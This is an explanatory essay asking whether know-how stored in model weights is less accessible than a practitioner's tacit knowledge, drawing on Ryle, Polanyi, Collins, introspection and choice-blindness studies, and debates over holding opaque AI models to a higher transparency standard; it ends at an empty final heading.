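# Is know-how in model weights less accessible than know-how in practitioners' heads?

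## What is know-how, and when does it count as accessible?

Know-how is the ability to do a task well, whether or not the person who has it can explain it. A cook who can hear when the fish needs turning has know-how, and so does a radiologist who picks out a tumour in a chest X-ray. Philosophers use the term "tacit knowledge" for know-how that its holder cannot fully put into words. Until recently only people held tacit knowledge, individually or in groups that worked together, but artificial intelligence models can now hold it too. Engineers train these models on large records of what skilled people wrote, decided and made, and the trained models can do some of the same work. What they learn is stored in their weights, the numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output.

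Whether know-how is less accessible in model weights than in practitioners' heads depends on what know-how is and what counts as accessing it.

### Ryle: knowing how and knowing that

The modern discussion starts with the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946), which attacked the idea that acting intelligently means considering some truth or rule and then acting on it. Ryle imagined a clever chess player who gives a poor one every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The poor player learns them by heart and can recite them on demand, but he still plays badly because he does not see which maxim fits the position, or sees it and cannot apply it.

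Ryle supports his chess example with a regress argument. Suppose every intelligent act required first considering the right rule. Choosing a rule and seeing how it applies can also be done well or badly, so they would require considering another rule first, and so on without end. Nobody would ever move a piece. Ryle concluded that no amount of knowing *that* something is the case adds up to knowing *how* to do something. In his view, people work out the rules afterwards by studying the practice, and the rules mostly help beginners.

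He did think, though, that one can always in principle, if not in practice, state why a skilled person tends to succeed. He denied that stating the reasons gives someone the skill.

Philosophers still dispute the regress argument. One reconstruction, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, needs the premise that nobody can use a piece of knowledge without first contemplating it, which an opponent may reject. Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how to*, traces the current debate to Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, who argued in 2001 that "knowing how" is a kind of "knowing that". On their account, a swimmer knows, of some way of swimming, that it is a way she could swim. They had to add that she must know this in a practical manner, because a beginner can learn the same fact when an instructor points at the pool, yet still be unable to swim. So even on the view most opposed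 to Ryle's, telling someone the truth about a skill does not pass the skill on.

### Polanyi and Collins: why some of it stays unsaid

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi (1966) observed in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* that people can recognise a face among a million but usually cannot say how. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) recalled the spy Klaus Fuchs, who hesitated over photographs of his suspected accomplice and recognised the man only on seeing a film of him walking. In the best-known example, a cyclist correcting a lean of angle α at speed v must steer into a curve whose radius r is proportional to v²/α. Nobody learns to ride from that formula, and most riders have never seen it.

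Polanyi's explanation is based on attention. A skilled person relies on many details while attending to the whole they make up, and the details help only while he isn't focusing on them. A pianist who concentrates on his fingers can bring his playing to a halt. Studies of a skilled worker's motions can identify some of the movements, which helps in training, but the learner must still discover the knack of combining them. Polanyi likewise answered the objection that teachers plainly do convey skills by saying that the pupil finds by his own effort something the teacher could not tell him.

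*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical critique of later work on the subject, asks whether the slogan means that some knowledge can't be told now, can't ever be told, or just can't be told all at once. The sociologist Harry Collins addressed this ambiguity in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) by distinguishing three kinds of tacit knowledge.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that the holder could describe but hasn't, either to keep it secret or because they don't realise the other person needs it. For example, a householder might forget to warn a guest that the back door locks only if you lift the handle. Collins found many cases in the 1970s among British laboratories that were trying to copy a new design of laser. No scientist succeeded from written sources alone; each needed contact with somebody who could already do it. One electrical lead had to be short, and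 people who copied a working laser copied the short lead too, without knowing that it mattered.

Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily, like balance on a bicycle. Others may work out the principles, but a human rider is too slow to follow them as instructions. (Collins has remarked that a robot with faster reactions might well ride by Polanyi's formula.)

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community. Riding a bicycle through traffic, for example, takes a feel for what other road users expect, which people acquire by living among them. In *Tacit Knowledge and the Future of Work Debate*, Piore gives the example of agents in a large bureaucracy who have wide discretion but learn to treat similar cases as their colleagues do.

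The division matters because the three kinds differ in how, if at all, they could be made explicit. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers, Collins held that people can in principle spell out the untold and bodily kinds, but that no one can foresee a way to spell out the communal kind. He also stressed that most skills involve all three. On his account, a machine can do much of a master baker's work but cannot judge how far a finished loaf can depart from the ideal and still be acceptable.

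Collins refused to credit machines with knowledge because they do not share human social life, and he classed neural networks (the kind of program behind current AI) with mechanisms. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* argues that he confuses a task with somebody's knowledge of how to do it, since a robot's success in riding a bicycle by formula does not make a human cyclist's knowledge any less tacit. The objection is a good one, but we can ask how accessible know-how is without deciding whether machines have knowledge. If know-how is an ability, a model that does the task well has some, and anyone who wants to check that ability or learn from it faces the same difficulties whatever philosophers call it.

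### How know-how gets into weights

In an invented example, a triage nurse has worked for twenty years at the front desk of an emergency department. She gives each arriving patient a level from 1 (needs a doctor now) to 5 (can wait). The computer record holds her level and the patient's age, complaint, pulse, blood pressure, temperature and oxygen reading, but not the colour of a man's skin or the way he lowers himself into a chair. The hospital decides to train a model on its 60,000 records.

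A programmer in the 1970s would have asked her for her rules and typed them into a computer. Several organisations, including the US military, funded studies of these "expert systems". According to Commoncog's blog essay *Why Tacit Knowledge is More Important Than Deliberate Practice*, researchers found it extremely hard to encode all the branches and exceptions because experts can report so little of what they do.

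Training a model doesn't require interviewing the nurse. The engineers turn each past patient into a row of numbers. The model takes one patient's row and does a long chain of simple arithmetic, mostly multiplying and adding, to produce five probabilities, one for each level. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random, so the first probabilities are guesses, say 0.2 each. The nurse had given this patient level 2. A formula called the loss measures the mismatch as a single number, commonly the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to her answer. Here that is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. A perfect prediction would score 0.

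The training program then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It moves each weight a tiny step in the direction that lowers it:

w(new) = w(old) − η × ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is the slope of the loss as that weight changes, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The next time a similar patient comes up, the model gives level 2 a little more than 0.2. The program repeats this for most of the 60,000 records, usually going through them many times. The engineers hold back the rest to check at the end whether the model also matches the nurse on patients it wasn't trained on.

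Nobody ever writes down that a sweating man with chest pain should be seen before someone with a sprained ankle. If the model ranks them that way, the ability is spread across many weights, many of which also help to rank earaches and burns. An engineer can print out every weight, but no line of the printout will read like a rule.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn in the same way, but they predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in an enormous body of text. People wrote much of that text as part of their work, so predicting it well requires some of what they knew. Developers then train the model further, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a checker can confirm are correct.

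In *Polanyi's Relevance for the Future of Philosophy*, Lowney (2026) sees the success of neural networks as strongly validating Polanyi, whose account of clues joining into a whole resembles them far more than it resembles rule-based programs. He thinks machines still lack something essential, a body to live in and to experience meaning through. His parallel concerns how networks and human knowledge are organised, so it leaves open whether clues are easier to recover from a network than from a nurse.

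### Copied know-how and found know-how

Capture means training a model on practitioners' decisions or work so that it can do what they do. The triage model is an example, and at best it matches the nurse. If the hospital instead trained the model on what happened to the patients afterwards, such as who needed intensive care within a day, it might pick up a pattern that no nurse has ever used. A chess program can even improve by playing against itself, without training on any human games. Such know-how was never in a practitioner's head, so we can't ask whether it was more accessible there.

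The line between copied and found know-how is blurred, because a model trained on a practitioner's decisions copies the answers but may find part of the method itself. Suppose the nurse moves a grey-faced man up the queue, and the record omits his face but says he came by ambulance, as many grey-faced patients do. The model may learn to rely on ambulance arrival. It will then agree with her on most past patients but start to disagree with her when the ambulance service changes its rules.

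### Seven tests of access

Know-how is accessible to the extent that people other than its holder can reach it. They can try to reach it in several ways, and for each we can ask whether it works with the nurse and whether it works with the model.

1. Can the holder state it? The nurse can give reasons for a decision, and a language model can generate some. A reason counts only if it names what actually drove the decision, which makes it a faithful explanation. A plausible reason made up afterwards is a rationalization, however sincere. The statement should also be of use to the listener: Polanyi's cycling formula may be true, and it helps no cyclist.
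2. Can outsiders test it with cases? They describe an imaginary patient, then the same patient ten years older, and see whether the level changes. The method asks for no self-knowledge. It does need a holder who can get through many cases and who behaves in the test as at work.
3. Can anyone inspect it from inside? This means examining the brain or the weights and finding there what a decision depended on. A full printout of the weights does not pass the test until somebody can read it.
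4. Can a learner acquire it? The measure is what a trainee can do alone afterwards. Words may hardly come into it. Commoncog's author taught several children to cycle in about an hour each, mostly by having them push off and glide on a bicycle too small for them.
5. Can the people who need it examine it? They might include a patient who waited four hours, a regulator, or a nurse in another town. The obstacles are often permission, money and law, and a skill that experts could study easily may still sit behind a contract.
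6. Does capture take in the whole of it? The nurse allows for a blood-pressure cuff that reads high, and has never thought to mention it. She knows the feel of a clammy wrist. She also knows how long a wait her colleagues will accept on a bad winter night. Her records carry traces of all this, perhaps enough for a model to recover it and perhaps not.
7. Will it last? She may retire, or lose her touch after five years in an office. A model's owner may withdraw it or lose the file. Lasting also includes keeping up when a new illness arrives.

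A skill can be accessible in one of these senses and not in another. Cycling is easy to teach but nearly impossible to put into words. Laboratories copied the short lead in the laser from one another at a time when nobody could have identified it as part of the skill. A claim that some know-how is "inaccessible" should therefore specify the kind of access and who lacks it.

### Two comparisons that people run together

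One comparison is between the same skill in a nurse's head and in a model's weights, to see where an outsider can reach it more easily. The other is between a hospital before and after the nurse retires. Before, it has both her and the model. Afterward it has only the model, because she trained nobody.

The two comparisons can give opposite answers. Suppose the model is far easier to test than the nurse, because it can rank ten thousand imaginary patients in an afternoon. Compared side by side, the weights are more accessible on that test. But the hospital would still lose something if it let her post lapse, because a doctor who doubted one of the model's rankings could no longer ask her about it, and a trainee could no longer stand next to her and watch. Conversely, a model that did worse than the nurse on all seven tests would take nothing away from a hospital that kept its nurses, and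 would give it one more way to get at the know-how, if a poor one. The charge that weights are opaque belongs to the side-by-side comparison and the fear that skills will die out belongs to the comparison of the two hospitals, so evidence for one is not yet evidence for the other.

The hospital that has only the weights also loses a source of new know-how. Piore watched factory workers take over new equipment from the engineers who designed it. The workers came to understand it differently, had great trouble putting that understanding into words, and often altered the machines to suit it. He cites the Horndal iron works in Sweden, where productivity rose by an average of two percent a year for fifteen years with no additional capital investment. The economist Kenneth Arrow attributed this gain to learning by doing. Without its nurses, a hospital would have to retrain the model to get similar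 improvements, using either what later happened to patients or records that by then contain the model's decisions instead of the nurses'.

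## How much of their own skill can human experts put into words?

The simplest way to get at the triage nurse's know-how is to ask her for it. If a doctor asks why she assigned level 2 to a man with stomach ache, she will probably say that he is seventy, his pulse is fast and he looks pale. It is harder to know whether those things led to her decision. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about how far people can report the causes of their own judgements, mostly using evidence from students and shoppers. Researchers who interview experts have instead counted what the experts leave out.

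### Explaining afterwards

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In what was presented as a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and almost everybody said it hadn't mattered when asked directly.

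In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent, for which the expected answer was Tide. Across eight such cues, learning the pairs doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer, from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all of them could still recall the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

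Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in this position do what an outsider would do and pick a plausible cause for the response. Nisbett and a colleague tested the idea by having women read a long file about an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five facts in the file, including whether she was attractive, had superb academic credentials or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant and then stated how much each fact had swayed each rating. Because different readers saw different versions, the researchers could work out how much each fact had mattered. For ratings of intelligence, the stated and actual influences had a correlation of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. The correlation was −0.31 for how much they liked her, 0.14 for how sympathetic she seemed and 0.11 for how flexible she seemed. A separate group,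 who never saw the file, guessed how such facts would affect them. They did about as well as the readers on every rating, and reached 0.98 on intelligence.

The experiments suggest that the nurse's reasons may tell the doctor only what any other nurse could have guessed from the chart, but they don't quite establish it. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that a cue which doubles the frequency of an answer leaves plenty of room for other causes, so a student who attributed her answer to her mother's washing may have been largely right. The stocking shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Critics also objected to the statistics, and when they reanalysed the job-applicant study they found clear signs that the readers knew something about what had swayed them.

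### Talking while working

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, attributed inaccurate self-reports to the questions people were asked. They argued that a person can report the few items she is attending to at any moment, because they are in short-term memory. If she thinks aloud as she works, she reports these items as they come up. If she explains the work later, she has to retrieve them from long-term memory, and she can only infer what was not stored there.

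On this view, the experimenters whom Nisbett and Wilson relied on often asked their questions too late. They also asked questions that people could answer from general knowledge, such as why somebody had accepted more electric shock than average. Sometimes they asked how people would have reacted to a different version of the experiment, which those people could not have had in mind during the real one.

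Ericsson and Simon also reexamined a puzzle from 1931 that both sides cite. The psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and most of them soon thought of making a pendulum. Fewer than a third said that the hint had helped. Ericsson and Simon pointed out that the people who forgot the hint were the ones who described the solution as coming in a single step.

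There is better evidence for reports that people give on the spot. In one card-sorting study, participants stated the rule they were following on each trial, and in only 11 of 34,408 trials did they put the card somewhere other than where they had said. Sorting cards by a rule is an easy case, since the rule is already in words. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that people who talked while making a decision produced more separate statements, and revealed more of the steps they took, than people who reported afterwards.

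Talking while working can change how people do the work. Ericsson and Simon describe clinical psychologists who took two or three times as long to make judgements when they had to explain them, and who seem to have weighed the evidence differently than when they worked silently. In a later test with four tasks, thinking aloud altered people's accuracy on two, simple addition and choosing between gambles. Reports given afterwards were worse, with substantial forgetting or fabrication on all four tasks.

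Practice makes a skill harder to put into words. Ericsson and Simon thought that as people repeat a task, the intermediate steps stop passing through short-term memory and only the result appears there. They compared this to compiling a computer program, which makes it run much faster but leaves fewer of its intermediate results visible. A novice may therefore be able to report a step that an expert can't. Even chess grandmasters, when they think aloud, tend to skip the observations that lead them straight to a move. The nurse might mention the oxygen reading that she stopped to check but not the grey skin, which she recognised at once. A listener can put some trust in what she says but can't conclude anything from what she leaves out.

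### Choice blindness

People will also give reasons for choices they never made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some rounds the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but on three of the fifteen he used a card trick to hand over the one they had rejected.

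People noticed only 13 percent of the 354 swaps immediately, and no more than 26 percent even when every later sign of detection is counted. Most people who missed a swap justified the wrong face. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found them just as detailed, confident and emotional as the ordinary ones. Some people praised features that only the wrong face had. Others gave reasons that fit their original choice, like the participant who was shown a solemn-looking woman and said he had picked her because she smiled.

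Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, used the same trick with jam and tea. Participants tasted two varieties and chose one. When they tasted their choice again, the researchers secretly gave them the other. Participants noticed no more than a third of the switches overall, and they missed at least half even when the two jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

Critics suspect that many participants noticed the swap and kept quiet. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had confirmed the effect and that people hadn't simply been afraid to speak up. Twenty years after the original experiment, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues tested this in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* by measuring pupils, which widen with surprise. They ran a computer version with 64 people and eight swaps in thirty rounds. Pupils widened on the swapped rounds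 whether or not the person reported anything, and participants often turned out to have noticed swaps they hadn't mentioned. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people are reluctant to report a mismatch but are not blind to it. That may go a little far, since a wider pupil shows that something registered, but not that the person knew she was looking at the wrong picture.

The social setting affects whether people report a swap. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues faked a computer crash mid-task and had an actor come in to fix it, playing either a competent or an incompetent researcher. On the next swap, 44 percent of students who had met the incompetent researcher clicked the button for "I chose the other card", against 11 percent of those who had met the competent one. By the last swap the gap had shrunk to 30 percent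 against 15, too small to be sure of with 77 students.

Philosophers have also suggested that people shown the other face change their minds. The reasons they give would then accurately explain their new preference, and their only mistake would be thinking they had held it all along.

What the doctor at the front desk should do next depends on whether the nurse sincerely believes her false reason or made it up to be polite. If she has no access to her real reason, no questioning will bring it out, but if she is holding it back, he can question her in a better way. Marchant and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people detected 33 percent of swaps in the usual procedure and 80 percent when an interviewer first took them carefully back through the moment of choosing.

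### Do experts know themselves better?

The participants in these experiments did not choose stockings, faces or jam professionally. Trained people seem to be somewhat better at describing their judgements. Nisbett and Wilson discuss a review of studies that mostly concerned clinical psychologists and stockbrokers. For instance, a researcher would have a broker rate a series of stocks from figures such as earnings ratio and growth potential, calculate from the ratings how much weight the broker had given each figure, and compare that with the weights the broker claimed. Every study that allowed the comparison showed serious discrepancies. Nearly all of them also showed some agreement, whereas Nisbett and Wilson had found hardly any elsewhere.

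The review attributes the agreement between stockbrokers' stated and actual weights to schooling. Stockbrokers learn explicit rules about which figures matter, so on this account they could have stated their weights before looking at any company. The review predicts that university admissions officers and car mechanics would be fairly accurate for the same reason. The researchers whose studies it covers had not checked this by asking each broker for his weights beforehand, or by asking him about another broker's weights.

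If Nisbett and Wilson are right about schooling and Ericsson and Simon are right about practice, an expert will be best at describing the part of her skill that was already in the textbook. She will be worst at describing what she has added over twenty years, which is the part a hospital would most like to keep. This is a tentative inference from two theories, but it agrees with what people have found when they asked experts for a complete account of a procedure.

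### Cognitive task analysis

Cognitive task analysis is a family of interview methods for finding out what experts know but don't say. Analysts use it mainly to design training and equipment. Versions differ, but an analysis of the nurse's job would go roughly as follows.

The analyst first reads the triage manual and watches several shifts to learn the vocabulary and see which decisions come up. She then interviews a few experienced nurses one at a time. She asks each nurse about a particular patient who was hard to place, rather than about triage in general, and has her go through the case from the moment he walked in. At every step she asks what the nurse saw, what else she could have done, what would have made her choose level 3, and what a new nurse would have missed. She writes up the answers as a procedure that lists the actions, the decisions and the signs that settle each decision.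 The nurses correct the draft, and where they disagree she goes back to find out why. Finally, somebody who has never done triage uses the procedure on new cases, and his mistakes show what is still missing.

Richard Clark and colleagues compared this kind of interview with simply asking, in *The use of cognitive task analysis to improve instructional descriptions of procedures* (2012). Ten trauma surgeons described how to place a temporary shunt in an injured femoral artery, the main artery of the thigh. Four spoke from memory, five had visual aids and surgical instruments in front of them, and one was interviewed using cognitive task analysis. The surgeons who spoke from memory left out nearly 70 percent of the required decision steps, and the interview produced a much fuller account than theirs.

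The whole comparison depends on a single interviewed surgeon, so the exact figure shouldn't carry much weight. It also covers only decisions, such as when to change course, and surgeons tend to be better at listing what they do with their hands. Still, surgeons who could perform the operation missed most of the points where a trainee would have to use judgement, even when describing it to someone who wanted a full description. More encouragingly, they could state much of what they had omitted once somebody asked about it step by step, like the householder's trick with the back door that Collins describes, though no interview would have conveyed how the artery feels under the fingers.

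### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

The builders of expert systems in the 1970s and 1980s needed complete accounts of experts' skill, because their programs could do only what the rules specified. MYCIN, a Stanford University program that advised doctors on blood infections, had about 500 rules. One was roughly that if the infection started in the blood and the bacteria probably entered through the gut, there is some evidence that they are of a type called *Bacteroides*. A "knowledge engineer" had to get such rules by talking with a specialist. Peter Jackson estimated in a textbook on expert systems that this usually produced two to five rules a day. At that rate, a system the size of MYCIN would take 100 to 250 working days. The Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum called knowledge acquisition the bottleneck of the field, and the term became common.

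The engineers found that specialists were more forthcoming when asked about the program's mistakes. They would run the program on a real patient's case, show the doctor a wrong conclusion and ask what the program had overlooked. To support this, Randall Davis, also at Stanford, wrote TEIRESIAS, a program that let a doctor trace the rules that had led MYCIN to a bad answer and immediately fix a rule or add one.

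Experts' poor knowledge of their own reasoning was only part of the bottleneck in writing rules for a computer. Specialists also had little time to spare, a computer needs to be told things that any colleague would take for granted, and a new rule can disrupt the old ones. Engineers who train a model on past decisions avoid this bottleneck, but they have no list of rules for a doctor to correct.

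### What experts can do besides explain

An expert who can't explain a skill can still pass it on in other ways, some of which hardly depend on whether she understands her own mind. She can demonstrate it, as the British laser builders did with their short lead, or have a trainee feel the sign directly, as the nurse can by putting the trainee's fingers on a clammy wrist.

An expert can also notice what a learner is doing wrong. If a trainee is watching the screen while the patient slides down in the chair, she only has to recognise the mistake. Seeing it brings out know-how that she would never have thought to mention in an interview, much as a wrong diagnosis from MYCIN did with the doctors.

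She can answer a follow-up question. The swap experiments and the surgeons' interview both suggest that the second and third questions matter more than the first. Language models answer follow-ups too, but their fluent reasons may also be rationalizations.

Finally, she can say when a rule doesn't apply, which Ryle's poor chess player could not. A nurse who has taught a trainee to move patients with high blood pressure up the queue can later tell him to ignore a reading because the new cuff reads high. She couldn't have listed all such exceptions in advance, but she doesn't need to if she is there when one comes up. This makes her help hard to store or share, since she can give it only to the people working beside her, when she has time, and while she stays in the job.

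## Is it a double standard to call models opaque when experts are opaque too?

Nurses, surgeons and stockbrokers can explain only part of how they reach a judgement, yet hospitals let nurses decide which patients wait. Many regulators and researchers hold trained models to a stricter standard. They call a model a "black box" because people can see its inputs and outputs but not how one leads to the other, and they want this explained before anyone relies on the model. Philosophers disagree about whether the stricter standard is fair.

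### The argument that machines face a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, objected to proposals like one from a committee of the UK House of Lords. The committee held that nobody should deploy an AI system that could substantially affect a person's life unless it can fully explain its decisions, even if this delays the use of neural networks. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, rejects their reasoning but sets it out clearly:

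1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If they are, people are wrong to demand that AI systems be more transparent.
3. So people are wrong to demand it.

The evidence for the first premise is mostly that people misreport the causes of their own judgements. Zerilli and colleagues add the case of judges, who have to give reasons that other lawyers read closely. A judge may decide which outcome is fair and then search the precedents for support. Appeal courts rarely overturn his view of whether a witness was telling the truth, because they didn't see the witness themselves. When a sentencing judge lists how much weight he gave each factor, nobody can see how he arrived at the weights.

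The second premise depends on what explanations are for. Zerilli and colleagues borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining what something does by its physics, by its design, and by the beliefs and desires that would make sense of its behaviour. Dennett called the last the "intentional stance". If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she spent too much last week and is saving for a house, a description of her neurons would add nothing her friends want to know. Zerilli and colleagues think a machine's decisions need only the same sort of explanation. For example, a car insurer could tell a customer that he would have qualified for the cheapest rate if he had done no more than 10 percent of his driving at night.

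Zerilli and colleagues also answer several arguments for holding machines to a stricter standard. One algorithm may decide cases for millions of people, but so may a supreme court, and they think high stakes call for more transparency whoever is deciding. Courts can't punish a program, but punishment exists to counter bad motives, which programs don't have. Committee members have to justify themselves to one another, but people often accept poor justifications. In a well-known experiment, people were more willing to let someone cut into a photocopier queue if she gave the empty reason that she had to make copies. This is weak evidence about how a panel of surgeons would behave, and they concede that the setting was informal.

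Their larger concession was that if machines became much more accurate and much less biased than people, regulators would probably be right to hold machines to a stricter standard to get the best out of them. They did not think this supported demanding more transparency in particular, because as far as they knew, nobody had argued that machines could be more transparent than people.

### How well people think they understand other people

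If Zerilli and colleagues are right, people ask less of human experts partly because they overestimate how transparent those experts are. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner tested this in *The Human Black-Box*, using three experiments with about 400 online participants each. Some participants read about a judge predicting whether a prisoner would reoffend, a recruiter assessing video interviews or a radiologist looking for arthritis in scans. Others read about an algorithm doing the same job. They all rated how well they understood how the decision-maker worked, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Half had to explain the process in detail before rating, which tends to show people how little they know.

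| Decision-maker | Average rating without explaining first | Average rating after explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm predicting reoffending | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm assessing interviews | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm reading scans | 3.17 | 2.61 |

People felt they understood the humans much better than the algorithms, but much of that difference disappeared when they had to put their understanding into words. Between the judge and the algorithm, it shrank from 1.39 points to 0.19.

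Bonezzi and colleagues think that people imagine how they would make a decision themselves and assume that another human makes it the same way. In a further experiment, they told some participants that ordinary people are good at predicting who will reoffend, and others that ordinary people are bad at it. Trying to explain the judge's method lowered ratings by 1.38 points in the first group and by only 0.48 in the second. What participants had been told did not have this effect on their confidence about the algorithm. In another experiment, having participants first write about how they differed from a radiologist cut the drop from 1.06 points to 0.36.

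The participants were lay people with no information about how the decision-makers worked. The experiments measured how well people felt they understood, and didn't check whether their explanations were correct. People may actually understand recruiters somewhat better than algorithms, since participants still rated their understanding of the recruiter 0.8 points higher after trying to explain. A doctor who has worked next to the triage nurse for years has much more information than these participants had.

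Bonezzi and colleagues warn that demanding more transparency from accurate algorithms than from less accurate humans may harm society. The British Psychological Society commented that this argument applies only once somebody has shown that the algorithm is better at hiring or diagnosis.

### Do people live up to the reasons they give?

Some philosophers deny that human explanations are as unreliable as machine ones. They argue that a nurse who says "I put him at level 2 because of his pulse" is both describing her past thinking and committing herself to treating a fast pulse as a reason in future. Her colleagues will complain if she sends a man with the same pulse to the back of the queue the next day, so she tries to be consistent. Her stated reason may then be a good guide to her later decisions, even if it was a poor account of the first one. These philosophers call this process "mindshaping".

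In the choice-blindness experiments, people defended photographs they had not chosen. In follow-up experiments, researchers asked the same people to choose between the same faces again, and they tended to pick the one they had defended. In a similar experiment, Strandberg and colleagues had people rate a political statement and then led some of them to believe they had endorsed the opposite one. Many didn't notice, and their attitudes were still changed a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for the view that wasn't theirs.

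The usual tools for explaining a black-box model do not change how the model behaves. One common tool varies the inputs slightly, records how the output changes, and fits a much simpler model to the results. Suppose a model for predicting reoffending relies on ethnicity, but the tool reports age because the two are correlated in the records. The explanation will stay wrong until a programmer notices, because it does not feed back into the model. A judge who wrongly said he had relied on age might at least start relying on it in later cases.

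People may not act on their stated reasons as consistently as this view requires, though. Its defenders point out that colleagues seldom accuse one another of inconsistency, but that may only be because colleagues seldom check, which would require comparing the nurse's decisions on many similar patients. The stockbrokers' stated weights differed from their actual ones, although nobody had held them to what they said.

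The defenders also point to where unspoken judgement comes from. An instructor first taught the nurse much of what she now does automatically from practice, and explained the reasons. If she has forgotten them, they may still be in a textbook. A model trained on her decisions can pick up the effects of her schooling, but that training doesn't give it the reasons.

### Training a model to follow its stated reasons

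The argument from mindshaping concerns current systems, so engineers might be able to answer it by building a different one. Suppose that the hospital uses a language model that gives each patient a level and a reason. If it puts a man at level 2 because his pulse is 120, an engineer can run the same man through it with a pulse of 80. If he still gets level 2, and nothing else in his record would justify it, the pulse was probably not what mattered. She can then add a penalty for such mismatches to the loss that training reduces:

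total loss = −ln p + λm

Here p is the probability the model gave to the nurse's level, m measures how often the model's level stays the same when the cited facts change, and λ is how much importance the engineer gives to m. With λ at 0, she trains the model only to match the nurse. As she raises λ, training increasingly favours a model whose levels depend on the reasons it gives.

If this worked, it would supply the missing link between explanation and conduct. The defenders of mindshaping expect it to reduce accuracy, because people use complex models to find patterns that don't fit into a short explanation, and a model that may act only on what it can put in a sentence loses those patterns. The nurse risks the same loss. If she makes herself triage by the reasons she can state, she becomes easier to predict but may stop acting on a patient's grey skin, which she never thought to mention.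 In both cases the stated reasons become true because the skill has changed to fit them, so a doctor still can't learn from them what the original skill was.

Training might also reduce m in an unhelpful way, by producing reasons too vague to test, such as "he seemed unwell". Because a model's weights normally stay the same after it gives a reason, a doctor who catches an inconsistency in the model on Monday will see it again on Friday unless the developer retrains the model or somebody adds a correction to its instructions. But the nurse can correct herself as soon as he points it out.

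### Two arguments for a higher standard

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) argue in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that people should sometimes demand more from machines than from other people, even if both explain themselves equally well.

They call one of their arguments the argument from determination. In 2018 a Boeing 737 Max 8 crashed as Lion Air Flight 610 and killed 189 people. An automatic system had pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor sent the wrong angle. From the intentional stance, the system "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. This is accurate, but it leaves out what investigators needed to know, which is that the designers had let the system rely heavily on a single sensor. The argument runs as follows:

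1. People should make important decisions as transparent as they can at a reasonable cost.
2. Some wrong decisions make sense only in light of the decision-maker's design.
3. People can often examine and change the design of an algorithm, but they can't do the same with a brain.
4. So they should, by default, demand explanations from algorithms that they don't demand from people.

The argument covers important decisions, such as those on loans, criminal sentences, college admissions and transport, where engineers can examine the system's design without excessive cost. Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that design matters for people too. For example, we explain a person's involuntary swearing by her neurological disorder, not by a wish to insult people. But neuroscientists can seldom trace a decision to the wiring of a brain, and nobody is responsible for that wiring as engineers are for what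 they build.

The Boeing system is an awkward example for trained models because engineers designed the part that failed and could read it. For the triage model, the corresponding facts are that the records omit skin colour and that the engineers trained the model on one nurse's decisions. The hospital can and should disclose these facts. They explain some of the model's mistakes, but not how it weighs a pulse against a temperature.

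Günther and Kasirzadeh's other argument, from "proper black boxes", is about that part. They imagine a network that recognises dogs in pictures from 1,200 input values, x₁ to x₁₂₀₀, each for the colour of a pixel. Inside, it might combine them into a quantity such as

x₁⁷ × (1/x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

Suppose that a quantity inside a neural network largely settles whether its answer is "dog". Nobody can translate that quantity into a belief, such as that dogs have four legs. Dennett's intentional stance explains behaviour by beliefs, and he allowed it only where it helps to predict that behaviour. Günther and Kasirzadeh therefore conclude that the stance doesn't apply to such a network. A simplified account may sound like a reason, but nobody can check it against a quantity they don't understand. People are left having to ask for an explanation of the network's design, which they never ask of a human.

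This argument applies only to networks that nobody can interpret, and researchers may learn to interpret some of them. It also draws conclusions about a network's behaviour too quickly from facts about its insides. Nobody can translate the firing of the nurse's neurons into beliefs either, yet her colleagues still predict her well by talking about what she thinks. The hospital can test whether "it moves older patients with a fast pulse up the queue" predicts what the triage model does. If the model really were a black box, a complete account of its design would consist of the weights and the arithmetic, which would not help the doctor understand it.

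### Unfamiliar mistakes

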